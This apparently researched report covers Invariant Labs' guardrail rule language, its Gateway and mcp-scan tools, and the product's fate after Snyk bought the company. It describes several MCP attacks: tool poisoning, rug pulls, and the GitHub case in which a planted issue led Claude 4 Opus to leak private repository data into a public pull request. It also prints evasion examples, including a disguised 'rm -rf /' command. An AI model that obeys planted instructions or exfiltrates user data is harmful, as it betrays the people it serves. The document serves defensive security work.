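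A violation in the input is harder to recover from. Suppose a rule forbids secrets in tool outputs and the agent has just opened a file with an access key in it. The output is already in the agent's list of messages, so every later request will contain it and should fail until the software removes that output. The blocked email doesn't cause this problem because it was never added to the list.

Gateway also supports streaming, in which the provider sends a response piece by piece. Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Explorer* says that streaming works normally, but neither this guide nor the Gateway guide explains whether Gateway holds the pieces back until it has checked the complete response. Developers who rely on blocking should test this.

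### Rules in a header or in a central store

Gateway can receive its rules in two ways. The agent can send them with each request, in a header, which is a labelled line that precedes the content of a web request:

```
default_headers = {
    "Invariant-Authorization": "Bearer " + invariant_key,
    "Invariant-Guardrails": rules.encode("unicode_escape"),
}
```

The encoding is necessary because a header can't contain line breaks and a rule has several lines. This method suits quick tests. In a larger system, every program that sends requests needs its own current copy of the rules, and many web servers reject headers longer than a few kilobytes.

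The other way is to keep the rules in Explorer, the company's trace viewer. Each Explorer project has its own Gateway address, and Gateway applies the project's rules to everything that arrives there. Each rule has one of three settings:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Block | Gateway returns an HTTP error |
| Log | the request passes, and Explorer marks the violation in the trace |
| Paused | Gateway does not evaluate the rule |

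According to Invariant Labs, a change in Explorer takes effect within seconds, without a new release of the agent. A team can therefore start a rule on Log, read the marked traces and switch to Block once false alarms are rare enough. But a mistaken edit can also stop every agent in the project just as quickly.

### What stayed on the user's machine

Invariant Labs first offered Gateway mainly for tracing and debugging agents, and its default settings reflect this. The hosted version received every conversation in full and stored it in Explorer. It also handled the customer's key for the model provider. Some agents, such as the coding agent SWE-agent, can't send extra headers, so Invariant Labs' *Invariant Gateway* told users to join the provider's key and the Invariant key into one string. Gateway then separated them and passed the provider's key to the provider.

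Customers could also run Gateway on their own machines, "to ensure privacy and security". By default, the local version still sent its traces to the public Explorer. To prevent this, customers had to change the INVARIANT_API_URL setting to the address of their own Explorer instance.

| Way of running rules | Result of a violation | What leaves the machine |
|---|---|---|
| LocalPolicy on a stored trace | an error in a report | nothing, unless a detector calls an outside service |
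| Policy in version 0.3.3 | an error in a report | the trace, for evaluation |
| Monitor in the agent's loop | an exception before the tool runs | nothing, with the same exception for detectors |
| Hosted Gateway | an HTTP error | all model traffic and the provider's key |
| Local Gateway with default settings | an HTTP error | the traces |

These defaults matter to anyone who wants to use the code now, since the company later shut down its hosted services.

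### What Gateway cannot see

Gateway can stand in front of an MCP server as well as in front of a model. It sees different events in each position:

| Event | In front of the model | In front of an MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| the user's request | yes | no |
| text the model writes to the user | yes | no |
| a call to an MCP tool | yes, in the model's response | yes |
| a call to a tool built into the agent | yes, in the model's response | no |
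| a tool's output | only when the agent sends it to the model | yes, as it comes back |
| what a tool does after receiving a call | no | no |

A rule about the user's request therefore can't match when Gateway sits in front of an MCP server. The rule about the inbox and outside email can, because it needs only a tool output and a tool call. But if a coding agent runs shell scripts with its own command, a Gateway on its MCP traffic will miss everything the agent does with that command.

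The last row shows why the Slack theft needed a rule about link previews. Gateway could inspect the call that posted the message, but not the later request in which Slack's own servers fetched the link.

When Gateway sits between the agent and the model, it receives only what the agent sends, so it misses anything the agent has cut from a long conversation. If the agent uses a second model for summaries and the developer has changed only the first model's address, Gateway receives none of the second model's traffic.

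### Tool poisoning

An agent that uses MCP first asks each server for a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments. The agent's software passes this list to the model. When the model requests a tool, a component called the MCP client turns the request into an MCP message and sends it to the server. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes this path for a travel assistant.

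The model reads the tool descriptions, so whoever writes them can insert instructions, an attack known as tool poisoning. The security company Trail of Bits calls such attacks "line jumping" because the planted text reaches the model before the agent has called any tool. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) points out that the malicious server's own tool may never run. The instructions can direct the agent to misuse a different server's tool, such as send_email, and Invariant Labs calls this tool shadowing.

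A server can also change its descriptions after the user has approved it, an attack known as a rug pull. In *Why MCP security is different*, Schneider gives the example of a server that supplies facts. It starts with a harmless description and later returns one that tells the agent to read the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and attach it to the next web request. This requires no software update on the user's machine, because the server sends the new text the next time the client asks for the list. Schneider cites Elastic Security Labs' finding that most MCP clients don't ask for approval again.

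### The scan and the proxy in mcp-scan

The command `mcp-scan scan` looks for poisoned tool descriptions. It searches the configuration files of programs such as Claude, Cursor and Windsurf, connects to the servers listed there and reads their tool descriptions. It then checks the text on the user's machine and through Invariant Labs' API. The project's README, *mcp-scan*, warned that this sends tool names and descriptions to the company and told people who objected not to use the scanner. The uploads did not include the contents of tool calls.

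Scanning an untrusted MCP server can itself be risky, because many servers are programs on the user's computer that the scanner has to run to get their descriptions. By 2026, Snyk had put a prominent warning about this in the README. The scanner now shows each command and asks for consent before running it, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in an isolated environment.

The second command, `mcp-scan proxy`, applied rules to live calls. Invariant Labs' *Proxying with mcp-scan proxy* describes how the command rewrote configuration files on the machine so that each program contacted its MCP servers through a local Gateway. When the user stopped the command, it restored the files. The protection therefore lasted only while the command ran, and some programs needed a restart before it began.

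| | `mcp-scan scan` | `mcp-scan proxy` |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | once, when the user starts it | continuously, until the user stops it |
| Inspects | tool descriptions | tool calls and their outputs |
| Can block a call | no | yes |
| Uses the company's API | yes | no |

The proxy's sample log shows how noisy the default detectors could be. In the log, the editor VS Code searches a server for scientific papers on a programming language, and the server returns the titles, authors and abstracts of ten public papers. The proxy then reports "Found PII in tool output. (124 ranges)", presumably because the results contain many authors' names. By default, the proxy only logged such findings. If the user had set it to block them, the agent could not have searched for papers.

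### A rule configuration

The proxy read its rules from a file in YAML, a text format that shows structure by indentation. This configuration applies the earlier inbox rule to a mail server that the user has connected to the editor Cursor:

```
cursor:
  servers:
    mail-server:
      guardrails:
        secrets: block
        pii: log
        custom_guardrails:
          - name: "Inbox contents stay in the company"
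            id: "inbox_outside"
            action: block
            content: |
              raise "inbox contents may have left the company" if:
                  (read: ToolOutput) -> (send: ToolCall)
                  read is tool:get_inbox
                  send is tool:send_email
                  recipient := send.function.arguments.to
                  not match("^[^@,; ]+@ourcompany[.]com$", recipient)
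      tools:
        delete_email:
          enabled: false
```

The lines for secrets and pii set the action for two of the four default checks. The other two look for links and for content such as hate speech. The last three lines disable the delete_email tool, which is simpler than writing a rule against it.

According to Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in mcp-scan*, a setting for one tool overrides the setting for its server in the default checks, and the server setting overrides the default of logging. Custom rules always run with their own action, regardless of these settings. A user therefore can't relax a custom rule for one tool in the tools section and has to write the exception into the rule itself.

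A custom rule can apply to one server or to all the servers of one client. It is unclear whether a rule for all servers can connect events on two of them, such as reading the inbox on a mail server and then posting to a Slack server. According to the README, the proxy checks each call against the rules "for the current client/server". If each server has a separate trace, the rule could not match the two events together. Many data thefts would span two servers in this way, so such a rule is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

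The published instructions were also inconsistent about the file. The guide named it guardrails-config.yml, while the README used an underscore instead of the hyphen and left out the "servers" line. In the guide's longest example, the settings for the client "claude" are indented under "cursor", so a program would read them as part of Cursor's settings.

### The GitHub case

On 26 May 2025 Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, which describes an attack that involved no poisoned descriptions. The attack concerns the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code. The server lets an agent read and change the user's repositories, or project folders. Anyone can view a public repository, and anyone with an account can file an issue on it, such as a bug report.

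Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They filed an issue in the public repository, complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition and asking the reader to go through the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author. Willison reproduces the text in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

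The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could view on the public repository. The leaked information included:

- the names of private repositories, such as "Jupiter Star"
- the user's plan to move to South America
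- the user's salary.

The user was fictional, and the company reported no case of the attack on a real account. But the sequence worked in the demonstration with a strong model of the time and an unmodified server. Willison described the setup as a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

GitHub couldn't fix the fault with a patch because it wasn't in the server's code. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful user could have refused the calls to the private repositories. But Milanta and Beurer-Kellner suspected that many users choose "always allow", as DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also reported.

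A scan for malicious descriptions would have found nothing here, because all the tools were genuine. A scanner can at most warn that a set of tools makes such a sequence possible. Invariant Labs calls this a toxic flow, and mcp-scan later added a check for it.

### One repository per session

As a defence, the company proposed a rule that keeps the agent in one repository. With the variables renamed and the message shortened, it reads:

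```
raise Violation("only one repository per session") if:
    (first: ToolCall) -> (next: ToolCall)
    first.function.name in repo_actions
    next.function.name in repo_actions
    first.function.arguments["repo"] != next.function.arguments["repo"] or
        first.function.arguments["owner"] != next.function.arguments["owner"]
```

Here `repo_actions` is a list of the GitHub tools that act on a repository. In the demonstration, the agent's first such call goes to the Pacman repository. The rule then matches the agent's first attempt to open a file in a private repository, before it has read any private data. The rule doesn't depend on the text of the issue, which is useful because the company found that many ready-made injection detectors missed the attack.

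Invariant Labs wrote that the rule preserves "full functionality within authorized boundaries". Those boundaries exclude a good deal of ordinary work:

- A programmer may want to fix a bug in a library after looking at the application that uses it.
- A contributor to an open-source project usually works in a personal copy of the repository and proposes the change to the original. The copy has a different owner, so the rule blocks the proposal.
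- A user who finishes with one repository in the morning can't start on another in the afternoon without opening a new session.

The rule may also let part of the leak through. To find the private repositories, an agent has to call a tool that lists or searches repositories, and that call doesn't specify a particular repository. If the rule ignores the call, the agent can still publish the private repositories' names.

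A narrower rule would let the agent read wherever it likes but stop it from writing elsewhere after it has opened a private file:

```
raise "wrote elsewhere after reading a private repository" if:
    (read: ToolCall) -> (write: ToolCall)
    read is tool:get_file_contents
    read.function.arguments.repo in ["salaries", "travel-plans"]
    write.function.name in ["push_files", "create_or_update_file",
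        "create_pull_request", "create_issue", "add_issue_comment"]
    write.function.arguments.repo != read.function.arguments.repo or
        write.function.arguments.owner != read.function.arguments.owner
```

The rule has to list the tools that write files, because text in a public repository is visible even before anyone opens a pull request. It also has to compare owners, because an attacker could create a repository also called "salaries". This version allows the contributor's proposal as long as the agent hasn't already opened a private file. But the developer must keep both lists up to date, and a private repository missing from the first list is not protected.

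In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir questioned whether the attack was news, arguing that anyone who gives an agent a credential should expect the agent to use it for anything the credential permits. GitHub also issues access tokens that cover only one repository, and it refuses any request made with such a token for other private repositories.

A restricted token protects better than the rule, since it covers search tools and doesn't depend on a proxy. Invariant Labs objected that token permissions are often too rigid. With the rule, the user doesn't have to choose a repository in advance, because the first call sets the limit for the session. A restricted token is the better choice for somebody who works on one project at a time, but somebody who moves between projects all day would have to keep changing tokens and would probably end up with one that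 gives access to everything.

### Trail of Bits on scanning an installed configuration

Trail of Bits raised the main technical objection to the scanner in July 2025, while introducing a competing tool, mcp-context-protector. The company argued that a scan of installed servers might catch an attack in the version the user first installed but would miss one that arrived with a later update. Its own tool checks every message between the agent and an MCP server. When a tool's description changes, mcp-context-protector blocks that tool until the user has reviewed the new text.

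Invariant Labs' partial answer was a feature called tool pinning. The scanner stores a hash of each tool's description, a short code that changes if the text does, and compares it with the hash of the current description at the next scan. Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* claims that this can "detect and prevent" rug pulls. It can detect them, but according to the same page the scan runs only when the user starts it, so it can't stop an agent from reading a changed description before the next scan.

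The proxy was a better solution because it monitored live traffic. Trail of Bits, which makes mcp-context-protector, acknowledged that the proxy served a similar purpose. Its only objection was that users had to start the proxy as a separate process each time, whereas mcp-context-protector stays in place once installed.

Trail of Bits also acknowledged two weaknesses of mcp-context-protector. It has no access to the conversation between the user and the model, a limit it shares with any proxy in front of an MCP server. And if servers change their descriptions often, users may get tired of reviewing the changes and approve them without reading. Trail of Bits recommends central review by security engineers for such servers.

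mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a short response to Trail of Bits, adds that developers can't easily chain several MCP gateways together. They will therefore pick one, and probably prefer a general gateway with logging and caching to one that offers only security. This objection applies to Invariant's proxy as well. The response's other complaint, that developers have to configure their servers through the security tool, applies less, because `mcp-scan proxy` rewrote the existing configuration by itself.

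### When the proxy mode disappeared

The proxy was short-lived. Invariant Labs called it "recently introduced" in the GitHub post of 26 May 2025. A copy of the project's README from 4 November 2025 still documents it, and a Darknet (2025) article from the same month describes both offline scanning and live proxying.

Snyk removed the proxy from the README at some point in the seven months before 30 May 2026. By then the tool was called Snyk Agent Scan, and the README listed only three commands: scan; inspect, which prints descriptions without checking them; and help. The README doesn't identify the release that dropped the proxy, and the command may have stopped working before or after the README changed.

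The package manager Homebrew kept the old description for longer. Its *snyk-agent-scan* page, for version 0.5.16, still describes the tool as able to "constrain, log and scan" MCP connections, although the proxy did the constraining.

In place of the proxy, Snyk offers companies a background mode that repeats the scan regularly and reports the results to a central Snyk service. Companies can therefore notice a changed description sooner, but the mode doesn't check calls. Without the proxy, Trail of Bits' objection applies to the tool in full. Anyone who wants Invariant's rules on MCP traffic has to set up Gateway directly.

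### Tests of the scanner

The only figures for the scanner's accuracy come from a competitor's small test. windshock, in *MCP Security Lab & Guardrail Tool* (2026), compared four scanners on 11 MCP servers built for the purpose, three of them safe and eight vulnerable. The list of expected findings had 24 entries:

| Scanner | Found, of 24 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| MCPScan, an unrelated tool | 0 | 4 |
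| Cisco mcp-scanner | 1 | 1 |
| Invariant/Snyk mcp-scan | 4 | 8 |
| mcp-guard | 24 | 0 |

The developer of mcp-guard also built the servers and wrote the list of expected findings, so mcp-guard's perfect score is unsurprising. Most of the planted faults are weaknesses in what a server permits, such as missing authentication or unrestricted file access, while the Invariant scanner looks for manipulative text in descriptions. windshock acknowledges that the tools are complementary. Two of the servers also use an old connection method that prevents current Python clients from listing tools, so the scanner may have had nothing to read there.

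The low detection rate is therefore little evidence of how well the scanner finds tool poisoning. The false positives are more concerning, because they made up eight of its 12 reports. With so few servers, though, one harmless phrase repeated in several descriptions could have caused most of the false positives.

In a second test, windshock used configuration files instead of servers. Five contained commands that look familiar but run an attacker's code, and five followed the instructions in ordinary product documentation. The Invariant scanner caught none of the malicious files and flagged one or two of the harmless ones. mcp-guard caught all five malicious files but also flagged four of the five harmless ones, although it had raised no false alarms on the lab servers.

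AppSec Santa (2026) found the same gap when it ran the scanner and Cisco's on 33 real servers with 433 tools in April 2026. It later added a third program to check configuration files and the origin of the software, which the first two didn't cover.

None of these tests ran the rule language on live calls, so they can't show how well the proxy worked. For companies considering the scanner today, the consultancy Rubinlake's *Agent Scan* sensibly recommends treating the results only as advice at first, and testing the scanner on configurations known to be safe or vulnerable before letting it block anything.

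## The purchase by Snyk and what became of the language

### The deal

On 24 June 2025, ten months after Invariant Labs became an official ETH spin-off, Snyk announced that it had bought the company. Snyk is based in Boston and sells tools that search software for security faults. The companies did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

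Snyk had recently launched its AI Trust Platform product line and its research arm, Snyk Labs, and it presented the purchase as an addition to both. In Snyk's press release, chief executive Peter McKay said customers could now use one platform for faults in both ordinary applications and agents. Manoj Nair, the chief innovation officer, wanted to stop new threats to agents "before they reach production". Marc Fischer, speaking for Invariant Labs, described agents as a powerful new class of software that needs more oversight and stronger security guarantees than older approaches provide.

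The release puts research ahead of Guardrails. Its subtitle begins with the "research bench", and Snyk praises the team and its work on tool poisoning and other attacks in the third paragraph. Guardrails appears further down, as a "transparent security layer" for agents. Snyk says developers can enforce "contextual security rules" but doesn't mention that Invariant Labs designed a language for writing them.

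In a longer post, Snyk Labs (2025) lists Guardrails ahead of three other products, Explorer, Gateway and mcp-scan. It describes the detectors in some detail and suggests connecting the code checks to Snyk Code, the company's code scanner. It also lists five areas of Invariant Labs' research, including a query language for prompting models and a method for forcing a model's output into a fixed format, but that list does not include the 2024 paper behind the rule language.

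Snyk Labs' post is unreliable on at least one point. The attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated using GitHub's MCP server leaked private data and did not depend on a fault in the server's code, but Snyk Labs wrote that attackers could use weaknesses in the server to execute malicious code.

Neither announcement promised to maintain the open-source projects. In *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs*, Dhanave (2025), a practitioner, compared the deal to the best "acqui-hires", purchases made mainly to gain a team. He expected the tools to remain available because Snyk had a history of maintaining open-source projects it bought. SiliconANGLE wrote that the deal was not solely about talent. Snyk Labs cited DeepCode, another ETH spin-off, as an encouraging precedent because its team became the core of Snyk's code analysis business. That precedent suggested a future for the researchers' ideas inside Snyk's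 products, but not necessarily for a separate rule language.

### What happened to each part

Snyk continued to develop the scanner, while work on the rule language nearly stopped:

| Part | Last known activity | Later state |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails code | update on 28 July 2025, some activity in early 2026 | public, with little sign of development |
| invariant-ai package | version 0.3.5, probably from late July 2025 | still on PyPI in May 2026 |
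| Gateway code | update on 17 July 2025 | public in November 2025 |
| Explorer code | update on 20 October 2025 | public in November 2025 |
| Hosted Explorer, Gateway and rule evaluation | on offer in October 2025 | reportedly closed in January 2026, unconfirmed |
| mcp-scan | in active development | now Snyk Agent Scan |

The 2025 dates for the code come from a copy of Invariant Labs' GitHub page made that November. They show that work on Guardrails and Gateway continued for about a month after the sale.

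The last package release, version 0.3.5, probably dates from the same month. Its PyPI page shows that Invariant Labs uploaded it with uv 0.8.3, a version of the packaging tool that came out in late July 2025. In May 2026 the page still described Guardrails as an Invariant Labs project, did not mention Snyk, and still included directions for getting a key to the hosted service.

What happened to the Guardrails repository after that is less clear. MeshKore's *invariant* (2026), an entry in an automatically generated directory, dates the repository's last activity to 12 January 2026. SourcePulse's *invariant*, from another index, puts the last code change about three months before June 2026, or around March. Both indexes may be out of date, and neither describes the change, which could be as small as an edit to the README. No newer package had been released by May. SourcePulse also counted no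 pull requests and one new issue over 30 days.

The project continued to attract interest after its development ended. The repository had 359 stars in November 2025 and 413 by the following June, though stars don't show that anyone runs the software.

### The reported end of the hosted services

In October 2025, four months after the sale, Invariant Labs' documentation still had instructions for new users to sign up for Explorer, create a key and send their agents' traffic through the hosted Gateway. According to an industry note, the hosted operations ended in January 2026. This is the closure mentioned earlier in connection with Gateway's default settings, and no available statement from Snyk or Invariant Labs confirms it. The January activity in the repository fits the date but is weak evidence, since developers change repositories for many reasons.

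If the report is right, Explorer, the hosted Gateway and the API for evaluating rules probably shut down at the same time. Invariant Labs' instructions for the hosted Gateway used an address on Explorer's domain, so closing that domain would cut off both Explorer and the hosted Gateway.

### From mcp-scan to Snyk Agent Scan

The scanner was the most popular of the projects, with 1,235 stars in November 2025, more than three times as many as Guardrails. Snyk moved it to the company's GitHub account and renamed it Agent Scan. Version 0.4 added checks of agent skills, packaged instructions that an agent can load for a particular task.

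As of May 2026, Snyk's README sets new conditions for using the scanner. Users must supply an access token from a Snyk account before they run a scan. Snyk still accepts bug reports and suggestions, but no code from outside contributors. It treats large-scale scanning through the standard API as abuse and blocks the accounts responsible. Organisations that want to scan a public registry of MCP servers must request access to a separate API.

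Agent Scan still saves its results under the old name .mcp-scan by default, but it no longer enforces the rules because Snyk removed the proxy mode that did so. Dhanave's prediction held in a limited sense. The tools remained available for some time after the sale, but Snyk maintained the scanner and let development of the rule language lapse.

### Policies written in plain English

Snyk launched its first large successor product, Agent Security, on 23 March 2026 (Snyk, 2026). One component, the Policy Agent, turns a plain-English request into "machine-enforceable security guardrails". These guardrails run in continuous integration, the automated checks that a company applies when its developers submit code. Unlike Invariant's rules, they check what software contains, such as a language model or an MCP server, rather than what an agent does with it.

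The result of the translation is a form. According to Snyk's *Policies & issues*, a policy in Evo, Snyk's product family for AI security, has these parts:

- a name and a severity, from low to critical
- up to 12 conditions, each made up of an attribute, a comparison and a value chosen from menus
- optional advice on how to fix the problem.

A user can fill in the form by hand or ask for a policy in Evo's chat, such as one that raises a critical issue when a particular model appears. If the user asks in the chat, the Policy Agent opens the form, and the user checks the details and clicks "Create".

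All the conditions in the form must hold, as in the body of an Invariant rule, but they describe a single asset, and each attribute can appear only once. Unlike an Invariant rule, the form cannot specify a second event or the order of events. A company could use it to forbid a particular mail server on its employees' machines, but not to allow the server while forbidding the agent from emailing outsiders after it has read the inbox.

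The form is easier to learn than a rule language, and it prevents many of the mistakes in Invariant Labs' own examples, such as misspelling an attribute, which users now choose from a menu, or accidentally putting a domain name inside square brackets. It is probably the better tool for a security team that mainly wants to know which models and servers its developers have installed.

Policies in a hosted product also depend on the vendor's definitions. When Snyk replaced its Risk index for models with a new score, policies based on the old index stopped raising issues. The two scores are not equivalent, so customers had to choose new thresholds and recreate their policies.

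### Checking agents while they run

A second line of products is closer to Guardrails. In December 2025, *From Code to Agents* (Huszcza, 2025) announced a version of Snyk's Agent Guard for the coding program Cursor. It used hooks, points at which the agent's software calls an outside program and waits for its answer before continuing. Agent Guard could block a command, remove a secret from a prompt or withhold a tool output that contained an injection.

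Several of Agent Guard's features resemble Invariant's. Huszcza described a "hybrid engine" that combines deterministic rules with machine learning detectors. Agent Guard also reconstructs the agent's full trace and looks for what Invariant Labs called "toxic flows".

Agent Guard was still in private preview in March 2026. On 23 June, Snyk (2026) announced Evo Agentic Development Security, which covers the tools that coding agents use, their behaviour and the code they write. Its behaviour component, Agent Behavior Governance, appears to be the successor to Agent Guard. Snyk set general availability for 29 June, but its blog post of 23 June described Agent Behavior Governance as an open preview. Snyk's *What's new?* lists the whole product, including Agent Behavior Governance, as generally available in July.

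That blog post, Snyk's *The New Security Control Point* (2026), makes the argument that Invariant Labs had made for its flow operator. Its example is an agent that reads a sensitive file and makes a network request in the same workflow. The product therefore considers the whole session, including the user's original request. It can respond to a risky action in four ways:

| Response | Effect |
|---|---|
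| log | the action goes ahead, and Snyk records the finding |
| block | the action does not run |
| steer | the agent receives advice to act more safely |
| ask | the agent must get the user's approval first |

Hooks apply to shell commands and file access as well as MCP calls, so they also cover what Gateway misses when it is placed in front of an MCP server. But the product works only with agents that Snyk supports. Snyk's *Agent Behavior Governance* lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A developer who has built an email assistant from scratch could put Gateway in front of the assistant's model but has no documented way to use the new product.

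Snyk also limits each machine to 5,000 hook calls a day. If every tool call triggers one hook before it runs and one after, that allows 2,500 tool calls. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would reach the limit in just under seven hours, and a developer who runs several agents at once would reach it sooner. The page doesn't explain whether further actions then go ahead unchecked or stop, which a security team would need to know before relying on the product.

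### Whether Invariant's engine survives

The announcements and main documentation pages for these products don't name the runtime policy language or mention Invariant's rule language or engine. Snyk writes that Agent Behavior Governance evaluates each action "against the policy" before it runs, but doesn't show an example of such a policy. The only documented policy format is the form, which can't describe a sequence.

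Agent Guard may contain some of Invariant's code. Like Guardrails, it combines strict rules, detectors and reconstructed traces, and Snyk owns Invariant's code and has no need to advertise its use. But any product that checks sequences of agent actions needs these elements, so the same researchers could equally have written Agent Guard from scratch.

The product may also use a different method, since Snyk writes that it acts on "patterns and intent" and considers the agent's objective. An Invariant rule made only of tool names, order and arguments can't determine intent, so a model probably makes some of these judgements. If so, customers would lose some of the predictability that Invariant Labs advertised, even if the product still uses part of the old engine.

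### What still works for someone with existing rules

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the published code, including in commercial products. Snyk can't withdraw that permission for versions it has already released. But the licence doesn't oblige Snyk to fix faults or keep a server running, so a developer's position depends on where the rules run:

| Existing setup | Depends on a hosted service? | What to do |
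|---|---|---|
| LocalPolicy | no | keep a copy of version 0.3.5 and its dependencies |
| Policy from the package's analyzer module | yes | switch to LocalPolicy |
| hosted Gateway | yes | run Gateway locally or check inside the agent's loop |
| rules stored only in hosted Explorer | yes | copy them out, if the service still responds |
| rules for mcp-scan proxy | no, but current versions have no proxy | move them to Gateway |

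The second row requires changing one name in the code. The change is worth making even if the hosted service still responds, because if it later stops responding, a program that catches the connection error and continues would run the agent without any check.

If the hosted Gateway closed, the failure would be hard to miss, because the agent sends its model requests through Gateway and would stop working. The danger is that somebody might quickly restore the agent by connecting it directly to the model provider, which would leave it running with no rules applied.

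Developers who control the agent's code can replace Gateway with a few lines. In outline:

```
from invariant.analyzer import LocalPolicy

policy = LocalPolicy.from_string(rules)

while True:
    response = ask_model(messages)
    result = policy.analyze(messages + [response])
    if result.errors:
        break
    messages.append(response)
    messages.extend(run_tools(response))
```

This ends the run before a forbidden call reaches its tool. Rules about tool outputs need a second check after run_tools, as they did with the 2024 Monitor class.

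Developers who can't change an agent's code can run the Gateway proxy locally instead. A local proxy may still send the rules elsewhere to be evaluated, so they should change the default address for traces and then test the proxy with access to Invariant Labs' servers blocked.

Rules that call the llm or llm_confirm detectors work only while OpenAI offers GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, and rules that use detectors with downloadable models need someone to keep hosting the files.

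There is no documented way to import Invariant rules into Evo. A company that moves to Snyk's newer products has to rewrite its policies, and the policy form can't express a rule like the one that limits an agent to one repository per session.

Strict rules, such as a test of whether an address ends in ourcompany.com, don't become less accurate with age, so it is reasonable to keep running them on the old package as long as somebody watches its dependencies for security faults. An injection classifier from 2025 probably loses accuracy over time because attackers keep finding new wordings.

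## What practitioners and researchers say about its limits

### Stars, downloads and a quiet launch

Few people outside Invariant Labs have published an opinion of the rule language. The company's attack research attracted far more interest. Its demonstration of an attack using GitHub's MCP server led to press coverage and a Hacker News discussion, but praise for finding the attack does not show that anyone had tried the rules.

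The launch of the language got almost no response on Hacker News. Beurer-Kellner, posting as lbeurerkellner, described the rules in a *Show HN* post in April 2025 and offered to answer questions. A copy of the page from 19 hours later shows one point and no comments. Posts there start with one point, so apparently nobody else had voted for it.

The repository has grown slowly since then. In November 2025, Invariant Labs' GitHub page showed 37 forks of the language's code (copies that other people make to change it), compared with 118 for mcp-scan. In June 2026, SourcePulse counted 13 new stars in the previous 30 days.

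The only available download figure, 1,473 a week, comes from Invariant Labs' *Apply rule-based guardrails to agent traces and tool flows with Invariant*, a directory entry from about May 2026. The figure is weak evidence of use because the entry lists invariant-ai on npm, the JavaScript package index, while the real package is on PyPI. Even a correct count would include automated systems that reinstall the package every time they test a program. Nearly all published instructions for writing rules come from Invariant Labs itself, which also suggests a small community of users.

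### A favourable view from a practitioner

The most detailed praise is in *Contextual guardrails for agentic AI*, the post that used the Slack theft to explain why a filter should consider the whole trace. Dhanave published it on his blog and also wrote about the Snyk purchase, so the two posts are one person's opinion. He lists seven capabilities and calls data flow control the most powerful.

His sample rule is not in Invariant's language. It begins with "deny" and curly brackets, as many older Rego policies do, and it calls functions such as trace.contains that Invariant Labs doesn't document. A version in the documented syntax would be:

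```
raise "link posted to Slack after reading a spreadsheet" if:
    (sheet: ToolOutput) -> (post: ToolCall)
    sheet is tool:read_spreadsheet
    post is tool:slack_send
    not empty(find("https?://", post.function.arguments.text))
```

Dhanave also writes that a configured rule fires "100% of the time", whatever the model or the prompt. That is true of the rule above, which tests only tool names, order and a text pattern, but not of all seven capabilities, because the checks for personal data and harmful content depend on a model's output. He also says data-flow rules define both allowed and prohibited sequences, but the language supports only prohibitions.

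Nothing in the post indicates that Dhanave had run the software. He also presents his own system, Genie, which applies policies written in the programming language Go to every message before an agent receives it. He treats Guardrails as a managed version of the same design. His post is much better read as support for checking sequences outside the model than as a review of this language.

### Yang's criticisms

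The most direct criticism comes from Yang (2026), whose paper *AgentTrust* presents a competing program. AgentTrust checks each action before it runs and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Yang makes three claims that apply to Invariant's rules.

One limit of Guardrails is that its coverage and precision depend on the policy the user supplies, as the faulty address patterns in Invariant Labs' own examples illustrate. AgentTrust depends on its rules too. On Yang's set of 300 test scenarios, its verdict was right in 95.0% of cases, and adding four rules for web domains invented for the test raised this to 97.0%. On another 630 scenarios it reached 96.7%, but only after Yang had patched the rules, so he doesn't present the result as a test on unseen cases. However, AgentTrust comes with 170 rules, while an Invariant user starts with detectors and examples and has to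 write most of the policy.

Yang also objects that simple disguises defeat text patterns. This Invariant rule is meant to stop an agent from deleting every file on a computer:

```
raise "deletes all files" if:
    (run: ToolCall)
    run is tool:run_shell({ command: r".*rm -rf /.*" })
```

A rule that looks for the text "rm -rf /" misses the command `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which does the same damage. AgentTrust rewrites a command in up to nine ways, for example by replacing variables with their values, and then applies its patterns to the results. Yang reports about 93% accuracy on disguised commands. An Invariant user could catch this one with a rule that reports every command outside a short approved list. That works for an agent that needs five commands, but hardly for a general coding agent.

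The third claim, that rule-based guardrails such as Invariant's can't reason about sequences of actions, is wrong. Yang's own example of a dangerous sequence is an agent that reads a file of secrets named .env, encodes it with the program base64 and sends it to a server with curl. The flow operator can express this:

```
raise "secrets file encoded and sent" if:
    (read: ToolCall) -> (encode: ToolCall)
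    encode -> (send: ToolCall)
    read is tool:run_shell({ command: r".*[.]env.*" })
    encode is tool:run_shell({ command: r".*base64.*" })
    send is tool:run_shell({ command: r".*curl.*" })
```

The rule matches only if the agent makes three separate tool calls. If the agent runs all three programs in a single command, the developer needs another rule. But this is a gap in the rule's coverage, and the language can still describe the sequence. Yang also marks the language as lacking semantic understanding, although a rule can call a language model to judge text.

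A more useful criticism is implicit in Yang's design. If part of AgentTrust fails, the program must return "review", and Yang wrote 13 tests to check that it does. Gateway has no documented equivalent.

### Do existing guardrails see only the current call?

Other researchers make similar claims about guardrails in general. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026) write that typical rules inspect the pending call and, at most, a flag set earlier in the session. Kamath and colleagues write that current guardrails fail to prevent violations of policies about the order of actions.

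Invariant's rules have linked earlier events to later calls since 2024, so neither description fits its language. Kekatos and colleagues don't cite Invariant, so their description may just reflect the systems they had looked at.

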